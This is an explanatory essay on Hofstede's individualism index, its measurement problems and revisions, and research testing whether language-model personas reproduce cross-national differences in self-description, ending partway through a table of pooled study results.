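# Hofstede's individualism index in language-model personas, and whether models reproduce national differences in self-concept

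## Individualism scores, self-concept and simulated people

Psychologists compare how people in different countries describe themselves, and some researchers now give the same task to large language models. Luo, Du and Qiu (2024), in *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt that begins "Imagine you are someone from Switzerland" and asks for ten statements starting with "I am...". They varied the country to cover 73 countries and regions. GPT-4's Swiss persona loved mountains, cheese and chocolate, spoke German, French and Italian, and was punctual. Its Guatemalan persona liked tamales, was a devout Christian and worked hard to support a family.

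Both lists are plausible, but plausible lists are easy to produce. Researchers want to know whether such lists differ from country to country in the way that real people's lists do. To find out, they need a way to place countries on a scale, a theory of how self-descriptions should differ along it, and a test they can give to both people and models.

### What the individualism index measures

The usual scale is the individualism index, or IDV, one of six scores that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. The first scores came from surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* defines individualism as the extent to which people feel independent, rather than interdependent as members of larger wholes. It compares people in an individualist society to atoms flying around in a gas, and people in a collectivist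 society to atoms fixed in a crystal. Individualism here means that others expect a person to make their own choices, not that the person is selfish. In a collectivist society, people know their social place.

IDV runs from roughly 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more individualist. In the list that Luo and colleagues used, the United States has 91, Switzerland 68 and Guatemala 6. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes the current scores, gives a rule of thumb in its *Frequently asked questions* that countries below 50 count as collectivist and those above 50 as individualist. It also says that scores are meaningful only by comparison, so a country at 43 is individualist compared with one at 28 but collectivist compared with one at 64. The consultancy replaced the IDV scores in October 2023, so researchers can correctly quote different scores for the same country.

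The individualism score describes a country as a whole, so it can't be used to infer how individualist a particular person there is. Hofstede advises reading the world maps of these scores as rough "climate maps", with quite a bit of variation inside each country.

### Independent and interdependent selves

Self-concept is what a person believes and says about who they are. In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) argued that psychologists had mistaken the Western version for the human norm. People with an independent self describe themselves mainly by personal traits, such as "I am creative", which they believe stay the same whoever they are with. People with an interdependent self describe themselves mainly by roles, relationships and groups, and their descriptions change depending on who they are with, as in "I am very polite in front of my professor".

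Their best illustration is about offering a guest a sandwich. An American host asks his friend Tom what he would like in it, and Tom says turkey. Both assume that a guest has preferences and should state them. Tomio, a visitor from Japan, may not know how to answer the same question, because he expects a good host to work out what the guest would enjoy. A host meets that expectation by saying he has made a turkey sandwich because he remembers that Tomio prefers turkey to beef.

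Markus and Kitayama set out the contrast in a table, which in shortened form looks like this:

| | Independent self | Interdependent self |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Bounded, stable | Flexible, varies with the situation |
| Most important features | Abilities, thoughts, feelings | Statuses, roles, relationships |
| Main tasks | Be unique, express oneself, promote one's own goals | Fit in, take one's proper place, promote others' goals |
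| Part played by other people | A standard for comparison | Relationships with them define the self |
| Source of self-esteem | Expressing one's inner qualities | Adjusting, showing restraint, keeping harmony |

They meant this as a tendency across whole populations. People with interdependent selves also have traits and opinions, but treat them as a weaker guide to behaviour. The typical American self may fit white, middle-class men of Western European descent better than other Americans, and an artist in Japan may describe herself as a nonconformist much as an American artist would. Later researchers have doubted the two-way split itself. Maricopa Community Colleges, in teaching material on the theory, describe the empirical support for the split as limited and cite a 2016 project across 55 cultural groups in 33 countries that challenged it.

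A prediction links IDV, which is a score for a country, to the independent self, which is an idea about persons. In countries with low IDV, people should on average describe themselves more by their roles, relationships and groups. Researchers have tested this prediction on people for decades, with results that depend a good deal on who took part, and Luo and colleagues applied it to models.

### The Twenty Statements Test

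Researchers usually measure self-concept with the Twenty Statements Test (TST), which the sociologists Manford Kuhn and Thomas McPartland introduced in 1954. According to Le Moyne College Library's *Link to the Twenty Statements Test and Background Information*, each person fills in twenty numbered blanks with answers to the question "Who am I?" Kuhn and McPartland gave the test to 288 undergraduates at the State University of Iowa. Many later versions supply the opening words "I am..." and ask for only ten or fifteen statements, because people run out of sincere things to say.

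The answers are free text, so coders read each statement and count it as a social self-statement if it names a role, a relationship or membership of a group. Luo and colleagues give "I am a mother" and "I enjoy playing basketball with my friends" as examples of social statements, and "I am extroverted" and "I love coffee" as examples of personal ones. A person's score is the proportion of their statements that are social, so someone who writes four social statements out of ten scores 0.4. A country's score is the average over everyone who took the test there.

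Coders can disagree about whether the basketball example is a social statement, because without its last three words it only describes a hobby. A coder who requires the relationship to be the point of the sentence will count fewer social statements than one who accepts any mention of friends, and this choice can shrink or widen the measured difference between two countries.

The test is cheap to give and still in use, but finding a representative sample to take it is much harder. In *Building the Ipseome*, an account of a large open collection of self-descriptions, Jones (2026) complains that one much-cited comparison between nations used a small group of psychology students at New York University to represent all Americans. That weakness in the human data is part of the appeal of simulation, but it also means that researchers may be judging simulated Americans by how closely they match New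 York undergraduates.

### Personas and five ways to give them a culture

A persona is a description of a person that a researcher gives a language model, with instructions to answer as that person. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) distinguish personas from personalization, in which the model learns who the user is but answers as itself, and from forecasting, in which it predicts what a certain kind of person would say without pretending to be one. All three set-ups should give the same reply when asked whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive, but their replies to questions about values often differ.

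A conditioning variable is anything a researcher puts in the prompt so that the answers will depend on it. Researchers commonly use five for culture, and these differ in how much the model has to fill in.

A persona prompt can specify as little as a country, as in the work of Luo and colleagues. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) also does this, with a basic prompt that reads "You are a person living in", followed by the country. The model fills in the rest of the persona from its training. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a more careful prompt, which instructs the model to answer from the values and norms "widely shared" in a culture while "avoiding stereotypes". These instructions are hard to follow together because a stereotype is a belief about what is widely shared.

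Another option is to write the values out in words. Dang and colleagues started from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in representative national samples. For each question, they took the answer option closest to a country's average and copied its wording into a profile, along with a name common in the country. They tested the profiles on three small open models, which had to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. The profile brought the choices closer to the human data than the country's name alone did, especially for Vietnam and India. However, every simulated Indian gets the same profile, while few real Indians hold the average view on every question. The profiles in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describe a single person's background, attitudes and values, with the instruction "You are the following person".

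Some papers use Hofstede's scores directly as numbers. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) represents each country by its six scores and treats them as loose hints about style, not as labels for anyone's identity. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes its simulated citizens differ by drawing a separate score for each one from a distribution with the national score as its mean and an assumed standard deviation. If the national IDV is 20, for example, one citizen might receive 12 and another 31. The amount of variation is therefore an assumption, and the method gives individuals a score that Hofstede defined only for countries.

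A subtler method is to change the language of the prompt without mentioning a country. It is based on the finding that bilingual people's answers can shift with the language they are using. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English. In their own tests of GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5, Hu and colleagues found no stable shift of this kind, and on some tasks English prompts produced the answers that psychologists associate with East Asia. Wedgwood and colleagues, working with newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that changing the language alone affected the answers less than any mention of a country did. A weak effect is to be expected, since a prompt in Spanish doesn't specify whether the model should answer as someone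 in Argentina, Colombia or Mexico.

The most detailed personas are based on one real respondent. For example, a researcher prompts the model with some of the survey answers given by a woman in Guatemala and has it supply the rest. A less detailed version includes the respondent's demographic details but not their opinions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* does this and adds that the model should not claim that the profile determines the person's beliefs. *SPeCtrum* (2025) uses the Twenty Statements Test (TST) with personas of individuals. Models received a person's profile and wrote twenty statements as that person, ten that other people would know to be true and ten that only the person would know. The aim was to match that person rather than a country's average.

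Studies often mix these methods, which makes their results harder to interpret. Ni and colleagues gave their culturally informed citizens Hofstede scores, a local language, a profession, a family background and past attitudes, while the comparison group had none of these and answered in English. Any difference between the two groups therefore can't be traced to a single factor. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a study of GPT-5 and five other models, is more useful here because it tests the prompt's language and the named country as separate conditions.

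### Why researchers sort simulated people by score

Cultural segmentation means dividing people, real or simulated, into groups by a cultural score, most often into high and low IDV. A researcher generates personas for many countries, sorts them by their countries' scores, and compares the groups.

Simulated people appeal mainly because they could save money. Luo and colleagues describe global human samples as immensely costly and hope that simulated ones will relieve the shortage. Ni and colleagues make a similar case for public policy research, where each new experiment on how citizens react to paperwork needs new participants because previous ones have learned what to expect. Wedgwood and colleagues report that personas are already used for A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product or message) and focus groups, both common in marketing. A company that could test a slogan on simulated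 people in forty countries within a day would have little reason to wait two months for a survey. Mediacom, an advertising agency, helped run the study behind the current Hofstede scores.

Splitting countries into high and low groups loses information, however. In the list that Luo and colleagues used, Spain has an IDV of 51 and India 48. A cut at 50 separates the two and puts Spain in the same group as the United States, which scores forty points higher. Luo and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by correlating the score with the answers across all countries. They used labels such as "high IDV" and "low IDV" only for their sample answers.

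### Three different questions

The question of whether a model "captures" cultural differences combines at least three separate questions. The evidence is good on one of them, mixed on another and discouraging on the third.

Markus and Kitayama's theory appears in many textbooks and websites, and models train on such text, so the textbook pattern may turn up in their output. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gave models a nationality and had them explain which emotion they would feel. The explanations emphasized harmony for China, family obligations for India and individual concerns for the United States, and some read like course material on Hofstede. A model trained on this material can write a more social self-description for Guatemala than for Switzerland without having any accurate information about Guatemalans.

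Does it reproduce differences that researchers have measured in people? Only human data from the same countries, on the same questions, can settle that. Wedgwood and colleagues give a clear way to score it. Let B be the model's answer with no country named, R its answer with one, and H the distribution of human answers in that country, with d a distance between 0 and 1. The gain from naming the country is then

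d(B, H) − d(R, H),

which is positive when the answer has moved towards the humans. When GPT-5.4 answered as a person from a given country, its answers moved by 0.193 on average but came only 0.031 closer to the human ones. Most of the movement went somewhere other than towards the people in question. The same model did better, at 0.073, when it had to predict what such a person would say, so a weak persona does not prove that the information is missing.

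A model could match Guatemala's average exactly without reproducing the differences among Guatemalans. Luo and colleagues ran each country's prompt twelve times on GPT-3.5, saw little variation in the answers, and cut the number to five for GPT-4. They had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, close to zero. That explains some of the sameness but not all of it, because Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a hundred runs per condition and still report answers with no variance on some emotional tasks. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* raised the temperature to 2 to imitate the breadth of a population. But a Guatemalan farmer of sixty and a student of twenty differ for reasons, and the farmer's answer to one question helps predict the answer to the next. Random wording lacks this structure, which a marketer would need to find the Guatemalans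 who would dislike a slogan.

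## How the individualism index is made and what it cannot say

The individualism index began as a by-product of IBM's staff surveys. Hofstede, who had founded the personnel research department of IBM Europe, compared employees' answers by country. He had some 117,000 completed questionnaires and began with the 40 countries that had the most. To be included, a country needed at least eight respondents in at least four of seven occupations, such as manager or systems engineer (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025, *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*). Hofstede later relaxed this rule to add ten countries with between 56 and 132 respondents each. The list eventually reached 76 countries and regions. Some of the later scores come from repeat surveys of other groups, and some are experts' "informed estimates", not based on surveys.

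Hofstede found the individualism dimension afterwards, in answers to an IBM questionnaire that wasn't written to compare national values. He averaged the answers to each question within each country, then used factor analysis to find sets of questions whose averages rise and fall together across countries. For example, if the countries where employees care most about free time are also those where they care most about challenging work and least about training, those three questions form one factor, and a country's position on the factor becomes its score. Each country counts once, so the first analysis had 40 data points, however many employees filled in the form.

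The individualism factor contains six questions about what employees want from a job. Wanting personal time, freedom in how to do the work and a challenge counted as individualist, while wanting training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills counted as collectivist. Hofstede reasoned that the first three express a wish for autonomy and the others express reliance on the group. Some of these links are hard to see. The question on physical conditions mentions good ventilation, for example, and wanting that seems weak evidence of loyalty to one's extended family. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that scholars broadly agree that few of the questions measure the central idea, which is whether people live in loose networks or tight groups.

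Hofstede's answer to this kind of complaint, written in 2002, was that dimensions do not exist but are "constructs, which have to prove their usefulness" by explaining and predicting behaviour. On that view, an odd question is acceptable if the resulting scores predict what individualism ought to predict, such as democracy and low corruption, and Hofstede's scores do. This defence justifies using the scores only where someone has checked that they predict well.

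### The current questionnaire and its formula

Hofstede and his collaborator Michael Minkov published the latest version of the questionnaire, the Values Survey Module (VSM 2013), in 2013. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks people to think of an ideal job and to rate the importance of its features from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). Four of the ratings go into the individualism index:

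- question 1: having sufficient time for one's personal or home life
- question 4: having security of employment
- question 6: doing work that is interesting
- question 9: having a job that one's family and friends respect

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, reproduce the formula from the manual:

IDV = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

Here m04 is the group's average answer to question 4, and so on. Lower numbers mean greater importance, so a group scores higher if its members value personal time more than job security, and interesting work more than a job their families respect. C is a constant that shifts the scores of all groups in a study by the same amount.

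An example with invented averages shows how the formula behaves.

| | Personal time (m01) | Security (m04) | Interesting work (m06) | Respected job (m09) | Score before adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 35(0.6) + 35(1.2) = 63 |
| Country B | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 35(−0.3) + 35(0.1) = −7 |

The two countries end up 70 points apart, although their averages on each question differ by less than one step on the five-step scale. Because the formula multiplies by 35, a shift of a tenth of a step on one question moves the score by 3.5 points.

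Researchers choose C themselves. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* describes the usual method, which is to set C so that the midpoint of all the scores in the study is 50. With only A and B in the study, C is 22, so A scores 85 and B scores 15. Including a third country that scores −37 before C is added raises C to 37 and doubles B's score to 30, even though B's answers are the same. Scores from different studies are therefore not on the same scale. Luther and Brown, who gave the questionnaire to language models, got a constant of 6.95. A model that gave the same answer to all four questions would have scored 6.95 and looked deeply collectivist.

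The manual requires at least 20 respondents per group, preferably 50, and at least ten groups. It has no method for scoring one person.

The four questions ask what a person wants from an employer, not who the person is. A link between these preferences and how people describe themselves is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. The answers can even be misleading. Someone who wants plenty of time at home because she looks after her parents and three cousins will raise her country's individualism score, but she may well begin her self-description with "I am a daughter".

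### IBM employees as a stand-in for nations

Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) point out in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* that IBM's staff were mostly well educated, well paid, white-collar and male. In a prominent 2002 critique, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney objected to drawing conclusions about whole nations from such a group.

Hofstede replied that he needed matched samples, not representative ones. IBM employed people in the same occupations, under the same corporate culture, in every country. If French and Indian systems engineers at IBM answered differently, neither the job nor the company could explain it, so nationality was the most likely reason. He could therefore measure how far apart two countries were even if the engineers were not typical citizens of either.

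This is a good reply, but it assumes that people with the same job have the same social position in every country. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that a middle-class person in France is close to the average, while the Indian middle class is roughly the top 5 per cent. Comparing the two may confuse the effects of nationality and privilege. The Culture Factor suspects a similar problem in the US score, because IBM's American sample was mostly white, and white Americans still score as more individualist than Hispanic Americans.

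Some strange results in the original list would fit this explanation. India scores as more individualist than Greece, and Portugal as less individualist than the Philippines. Hungary has the highest score in Europe after the United Kingdom.

Newer surveys allow a check on how much Hofstede's reliance on IBM employees distorted his scores. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025), in *Individualism–Collectivism*, built a new index for 102 countries and territories from recent surveys. Their *Online Supplementary Materials* compare Hofstede's scores with four newer measures of individualism or closely related values in 37 countries. The correlations run from 0.70 to 0.79, which means that Hofstede's scores share between about half and three-fifths of their variation with each newer measure. The IBM sample therefore produced a usable rough ranking of countries.

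The errors seem systematic, however. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025), a University of Sussex account of the same research, reports that the old scores put English-speaking Western countries 27 points too high on individualism and East Asian countries 22 points too low. If these estimates are even roughly right, the old list is least reliable for the comparison psychologists have made most often, between Americans and East Asians. Minkov co-wrote the research paper, so the new index isn't independent of his earlier work revising Hofstede's index.

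### Whether the four questions measure one thing

If four questions all measure individualism, countries that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of questions, k, and their average correlation with each other, r:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By convention, an alpha above 0.70 is acceptable. Hofstede's original six questions reached 0.77, which implies an average correlation of about 0.36.

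The later versions have been much less reliable. Spector, Cooper and Sparks tested the 1994 version in 23 countries and found generally poor reliability, with some negative values. Hofstede answered that the country scores were known to be valid, so the scale had to be reliable, and that Spector's team might have used badly matched samples. Spector and Cooper then controlled for the make-up of their samples, but reliability did not improve.

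Gerlach and Eriksson ran the largest test of the 2013 version, on 22,863 people in 57 countries, about four-fifths of them students. The four individualism questions had an alpha of 0.04, which implies an average correlation of about 0.01 between them, so a country's answer to one question is almost no help in predicting its answers to the others. To address Hofstede's objection about matching, they repeated the test on 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, and alpha rose to 0.13.

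Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their totals with the official country scores of the time, since loosely related questions can still produce correct totals, just as a decathlon score can rank athletes across very different events. The correlation was 0.23, far below the 0.60 that they required. The question on personal time correlated at −0.20, slightly in the wrong direction, though a figure that small could be chance in 51 countries.

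Gerlach and Eriksson conclude that the fault lies in the questionnaire rather than in the student sample. The students were young and may have had little work experience, which is a drawback when the questions are about jobs. But their answers to other questions, on the value of autonomy, matched those of the representative samples in the WVS reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.65 across 46 countries. Gerlach and Eriksson also suspect that the original alpha of 0.77 was partly an artefact, because Hofstede picked the questions after seeing the answers.

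The older published scores rest mainly on the IBM questions and the revised ones on other surveys, so neither set comes from the 2013 questionnaire (VSM 2013). When researchers give the VSM 2013 to a language model and compare the result with a published score, they are looking for a match that the answers of 22,863 people did not produce.

### Differences between countries and between people

Even a perfectly accurate country score is an average, and people vary widely around it. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Komisarof and Akaliyski attribute some of this variation to demographic differences, with young, educated, female and urban people tending to hold more individualist values than old, less educated, male and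 rural people.

Suppose that 80% of the variation in some individualist attitude is within countries and 20% is between them, and that the attitude follows a bell curve within each country. If one country is a standard deviation above the average for countries and another is a standard deviation below it, a random person from the first will be more individualist than a random person from the second about 76 times out of 100. That difference is large enough to be useful in planning a campaign for a million people, but it is a poor basis for guessing how individualist any one of them is.

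Guessing how individualist a person is from their country's score is the mildest form of the ecological fallacy, inferring something about individuals from a relation between group averages. For example, corruption is more common in collectivist countries, but most people there may never pay or take a bribe.

In a more serious form of this problem, the dimension does not exist at the level of individuals. Answers to two questions can be positively correlated across countries but negatively correlated within each country. Employees in rich countries may ask for both interesting work and free evenings, because they can afford to, while employees in poor countries put security first. But within any one country, the people with the most interesting jobs may be the ones who gave up their evenings. Adding the two answers then gives a meaningful score for a country but not for a person, because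 individual differences on the two questions cancel out.

Minkov analysed country averages on 14 questions and found two dimensions, one of which was individualism. When he and his colleagues analysed individual Americans' answers to the same questions, they found four dimensions, none of which corresponded to individualism. Hofstede had also looked for his dimensions among individuals and failed to find them.

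Hofstede accepted that the index doesn't measure individuals, because he saw a national score as describing the system that people grow up in. In his phrase, cultures are not "king-size individuals". The Culture Factor likewise holds that a country's score matters to everyone there, whatever their personality, because everyone has been socialized in its culture. The psychologists Fischer and Poortinga disagree. They consider it important that a dimension have the same structure among individuals as among countries, because it would then help explain how a society and its members shape each other.

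Either view rules out giving each simulated citizen a personal IDV score. If the dimension doesn't exist among individuals, no questionnaire could measure it in a real person.

### Scores from around 1970

Most of the original scores are more than fifty years old. *Global Increases in Individualism* (2017) examined 51 years of data on practices and values in 78 countries and found individualism rising in most of them.

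Hofstede replied that countries change in parallel. If every country becomes more individualist at the same rate, the ranking and any correlation with the old scores stay the same. Decent evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. *Global Increases in Individualism* found that differences between countries remain sizable. Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn (2015) compared older and younger generations and found that the young were more individualist on average, while countries mostly kept their relative positions. A meta-analysis by Taras, Steel and Kirkman found that later studies matched Hofstede's scores fairly well, though the match weakened with time. Gerlach and Eriksson add that studies with contrary results may have gone unpublished.

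Individualism tends to rise with wealth, and wealth has grown at different rates in different countries. Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore overtook many countries that had been richer, while Argentina, Iran and Peru fell behind. A ranking that keeps the order of 1970 is therefore likely to be most out of date for the countries whose relative wealth changed most.

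### Minkov's revision

Minkov started again with new data, from a survey that Hofstede Insights (now The Culture Factor) ran with Mediacom in 2015. He began the work with Hofstede, but they disagreed about how much to change, and Minkov continued separately. *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt, Schachner and colleagues, 2017) used the answers of 52,974 people, drawn to represent the populations of 56 countries. The survey yielded scores for 55 countries, and Minkov and Kaasa added another 47 from the WVS in 2022, for a total of 102.

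The revision also changed the meaning of the score. Minkov describes collectivism as a combination of pressure to conform, the pursuit of power and status, and favouring one's own group over outsiders. Hofstede had treated hierarchy as a separate dimension, but Minkov merged it with collectivism because the two are statistically hard to tell apart across countries. His questions cover hardly any of the original subject matter.

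| Source | Counts as individualist | Counts as collectivist |
|---|---|---|
| IBM surveys, 1967–1973 | Wanting personal time, freedom and challenge at work | Wanting training, good physical conditions and full use of skills |
| VSM 2013 | Wanting personal time and interesting work | Wanting security and a job that family and friends respect |
| 2015 survey | Letting people break useless rules, arguing with equals, ignoring religious rules, not wanting to be a boss, seeing fame as useless, doing favours only in return, being punctual | The opposite of each |
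| WVS questions used for 47 more countries | Finding homosexuality, abortion and divorce justifiable | Finding them unjustifiable |

Some of these choices seem hard to defend. Punctuality is included because arriving on time supposedly shows respect for people outside one's own group, but Minkov and his colleagues admitted that this part was "not strongly convincing". Wanting fame could as easily be a sign of individualism. The two sets of questions also produce different top-ranked countries, the Netherlands in the 2015 survey and Sweden with the WVS questions.

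The new scores perform better by Hofstede's own standard. They correlate more strongly than his do with the rule of law and political freedom, which both men expected to go with individualism. They also put India, Portugal and Hungary near countries with similar histories and incomes. They correlate at 0.75 with the old scores, so the picture is broadly the same, but the main contrast now runs from north to south, with north-western Europe at the individualist end and Africa, the Middle East and South Asia at the collectivist end.

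Hofstede's son Gert Jan, who looks after his father's website, rejects the new scores. In *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool* he calls Minkov's individualism a different concept based on different data, and objects to giving it the old name. The table of questions supports his objection to the name. But he also complains that few observers would call Japan more individualist than the United States, and that argument relies on the impression that the new data put in doubt.

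### Which countries change sides

The Culture Factor adopted Minkov and Kaasa's individualism scores on 16 October 2023. It kept Hofstede's scores for four of the other five dimensions, so anyone who copies a full set of six from its website gets a mixture of two models. Hofstede's own website still has the original individualism scores. The Culture Factor's website also showed them for a few days in March 2025 because of a technical error.

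The old figures also appear elsewhere. AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a handout from a student exchange organization, lists Japan at 46 and South Korea at 18. Global Cement's *Getting to know you*, a trade magazine article, lists China at 20. Luo and colleagues also used the original list for their 73 countries, as its score of 91 for the United States shows.

| Country | Original IDV | Position after the revision | With a cut at 50 |
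|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 60 | High on both lists |
| Germany | 67 | Within the most individualist region | High on both lists |
| Japan | 46 | 62 | Moves from low to high |
| China | 20 | Closer to the midpoint | Low on the old list, nearer the line on the new |
| South Korea | 18 | Among the high scorers in the 2025 index | Moves from low to high |

On the old list, a cut at 50 separates the United States and Germany from all three East Asian countries, which matches the textbook contrast between West and East. On the revised scores, the three East Asian countries no longer fall in the same group, and Japan is 2 points above the United States instead of 45 below. Taiwan scored 17 in the older version of The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool*, but Harris names it with Japan and South Korea as a society that now scores high. A study that finds a difference between "high-IDV"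 and "low-IDV" personas might therefore find no difference, or a different one, if it used the other set of scores.

Japan's new score is less surprising than it seems, because Japan was slightly above the middle of Hofstede's own ranking and most other global measures put it close to the United States. The index built by Akaliyski and colleagues puts the two countries 2.2 points apart.

All these measures rely on questionnaires. Springer Nature Communities' *New Collectivism Index Offers Dataset for Exploring Regional Differences* argues that questionnaires measure culture poorly, because translations differ and people in different countries use rating scales differently. It treats the finding that Americans are more collectivist than Japanese as a puzzle about surveys, because that finding contradicts what historians and political scientists generally believe.

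Part of the dispute is about what individualism means. Minkov and his colleagues count the weak American welfare state as evidence of collectivism, because people without state support must fall back on their families. Many American conservatives would call the same arrangement self-reliance. In Japan the extended family has weakened, which looks individualist, but companies and student clubs demand a loyalty that looks collectivist. Komisarof and Akaliyski wrote their paper together without resolving their disagreement about the Japanese. Komisarof, an American who has lived in Japan for 27 years, finds them clearly more collectivist, while Akaliyski, an Eastern European who lived there for two, finds them far more individualist than their reputation suggests.

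Neither list shows how Japanese people see themselves because, as Komisarof and Akaliyski point out, Minkov's questions, like Hofstede's, don't cover whether people base their identity on groups or on themselves. Markus and Kitayama used Japan as a leading example of the interdependent self. If they were right and the revised score is too, Japan is a fairly individualist society where many people define themselves through others, and nobody has yet explained how that could happen.

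## How people in different countries describe themselves

Markus and Kitayama introduced their theory of independent and interdependent selves with a story about two companies. To raise productivity, a small Texas firm told its employees to look in the mirror before work and say "I am beautiful" 100 times. A Japanese supermarket in New Jersey had its staff join hands each morning and call one another beautiful.

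Examples from two companies can't show how most people in either country see themselves, so psychologists used the Twenty Statements Test (TST) and later rating scales. To reproduce national differences in self-concept, language-model personas have to match what these studies found in real people.

### Japanese and American students

In *Culture and Self-Perception in Japan and the United States* (1989), Steven Cousins gave the TST to college students in both countries and counted how often they described themselves with a plain psychological trait, such as "I am honest". The American students did this more often, while the Japanese students more often named a social role or said what they did in a particular setting, as the theory predicts.

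Cousins also used a second form that asked students to describe themselves at home, at school or with close friends. This reversed the result, with the Japanese students using more plain traits than the Americans, who tended to qualify theirs.

The reversal makes sense if the theory is right. A person who expects to be different with parents, teachers and friends may find "Who am I?" hard to answer in the abstract, but once the question specifies "at home", she can write that she is lazy. An American who thinks of her character as the same everywhere may worry that "lazy at home" implies she is lazy in general, so she writes "sometimes lazy". The Japanese students had plenty of traits to report, but the standard form made that harder. Adding "at home" to the question therefore leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about Japanese selves.

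Kanagawa, Cross and Markus (2001), in *Who am I?*, varied the actual setting instead of the wording. Japanese and American women described themselves alone in a booth, with another student, with a faculty member or in a group. The setting affected the Japanese women's descriptions more than the American women's, and the Japanese women's descriptions were also more negative. Each woman took part in only one setting, so the study compared different women and didn't measure how one woman's description changed between settings.

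Whether national individualism predicts these results depends on which list of scores is used. On Hofstede's original list, the United States scores far above Japan, so the American students should describe themselves more independently, and on the standard form they did. On the revised list, the two countries score almost the same, so there should be no difference. Comparing only these two countries can't show which list is right, because they differ in many ways besides individualism.

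### Kenya, India and a university in Illinois

The largest differences on the TST come from Kenya. Ma and Schoeneman (1997), in *Individualism Versus Collectivism*, predicted that Kenyans from traditional communities would give more social self-statements than Americans, and that urban and educated Kenyans would give fewer than traditional ones. Around 80 per cent of statements from the Masai and the Samburu, two traditionally cattle-herding peoples, were social. The share was somewhat over half for workers in Nairobi and under 20 per cent for students at the University of Nairobi, which was close to the figure for American students.

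The gap within Kenya was many times larger than the gap between Kenyan and American students. A single national score can't predict this because it is the same for a Samburu herder and a student in Nairobi. Testing only students would have suggested that Kenya and the United States hardly differ, while comparing Samburu herders with American students would have shown one of the biggest cultural differences in psychology.

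The herders' figure may also partly reflect how they understood the task. Someone who has rarely filled in a questionnaire may take "Who am I?" as a stranger asking about their family and clan, and politely give that information.

The evidence for India is closer to what the original scores predict. Dhawan, Roseman and colleagues (1995), in *Self-Concepts Across Two Cultures*, gave the test to college students in India and the United States. The Indian students mentioned their social identity more, and the Americans evaluated themselves more. Comparing students with students holds education roughly constant, though college students are less typical of the population in India than in the United States.

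A two-minute exercise can change how people describe themselves. In *Some Tests of the Distinction Between the Private Self and the Collective Self* (1991), Trafimow, Triandis and Goto had students think about either what made them different from their family and friends or what they had in common with them. Students who thought about what they had in common then gave more group-related statements on the TST. Students of Chinese background also gave more of these statements than students of European background.

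All of these students attended the same American university, so the experiment tests cultural background, not national individualism. The same effect is still a risk in simulations, because describing a persona's parents and siblings before asking for ten "I am" statements primes the model much as the two minutes of reflection primed the students.

### How the coding changes the result

These researchers counted different things. Ma and Schoeneman counted social statements, while Cousins's striking result concerned plain traits. Dhawan and colleagues sorted statements into five categories: social identity, ideological beliefs, interests, ambitions and self-evaluations. The invented list below shows how the same five statements might be counted under each approach.

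| Statement | Social or personal? | Plain trait? | One of five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am honest | Personal | Yes | Self-evaluation |
| I am a daughter | Social | No | Social identity |
| I am quiet with my professors | Depends on the coder | No, because she qualifies it | Self-evaluation |
| I play tennis on Saturdays | Personal | No | Interest |
| I want to see Brazil | Personal | No | Ambition |

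Only one of the five statements on this woman's list is a plain trait, so she looks interdependent by Cousins's count, but only one is clearly social, so she looks independent by Ma and Schoeneman's. The counts disagree because hobbies and wishes are neither traits nor relationships. A researcher who compares a model's social statements with a human study of plain traits could find a match or mismatch that is due entirely to how the statements were coded.

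The classic TST studies also cover very few groups each, usually two and at most five, which is too few to estimate a correlation between national individualism and self-description. The evidence from many countries comes from rating scales, on which people rate how much they agree with researchers' statements.

### Japan and Korea in the pooled data

Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), asked whether Americans really are more individualist and less collectivist than other people. They pooled 50 studies that had given individualism or collectivism scales to Americans or Canadians and to people elsewhere. For each comparison they calculated

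d = (American mean − other country's mean) / pooled standard deviation,

with a small correction for sample size. A positive d means that the Americans scored higher. If the usual view is right, d should be positive for individualism and negative for collectivism.

| Compared with | Individualism (d) | Collectivism (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |
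| Mainland China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |

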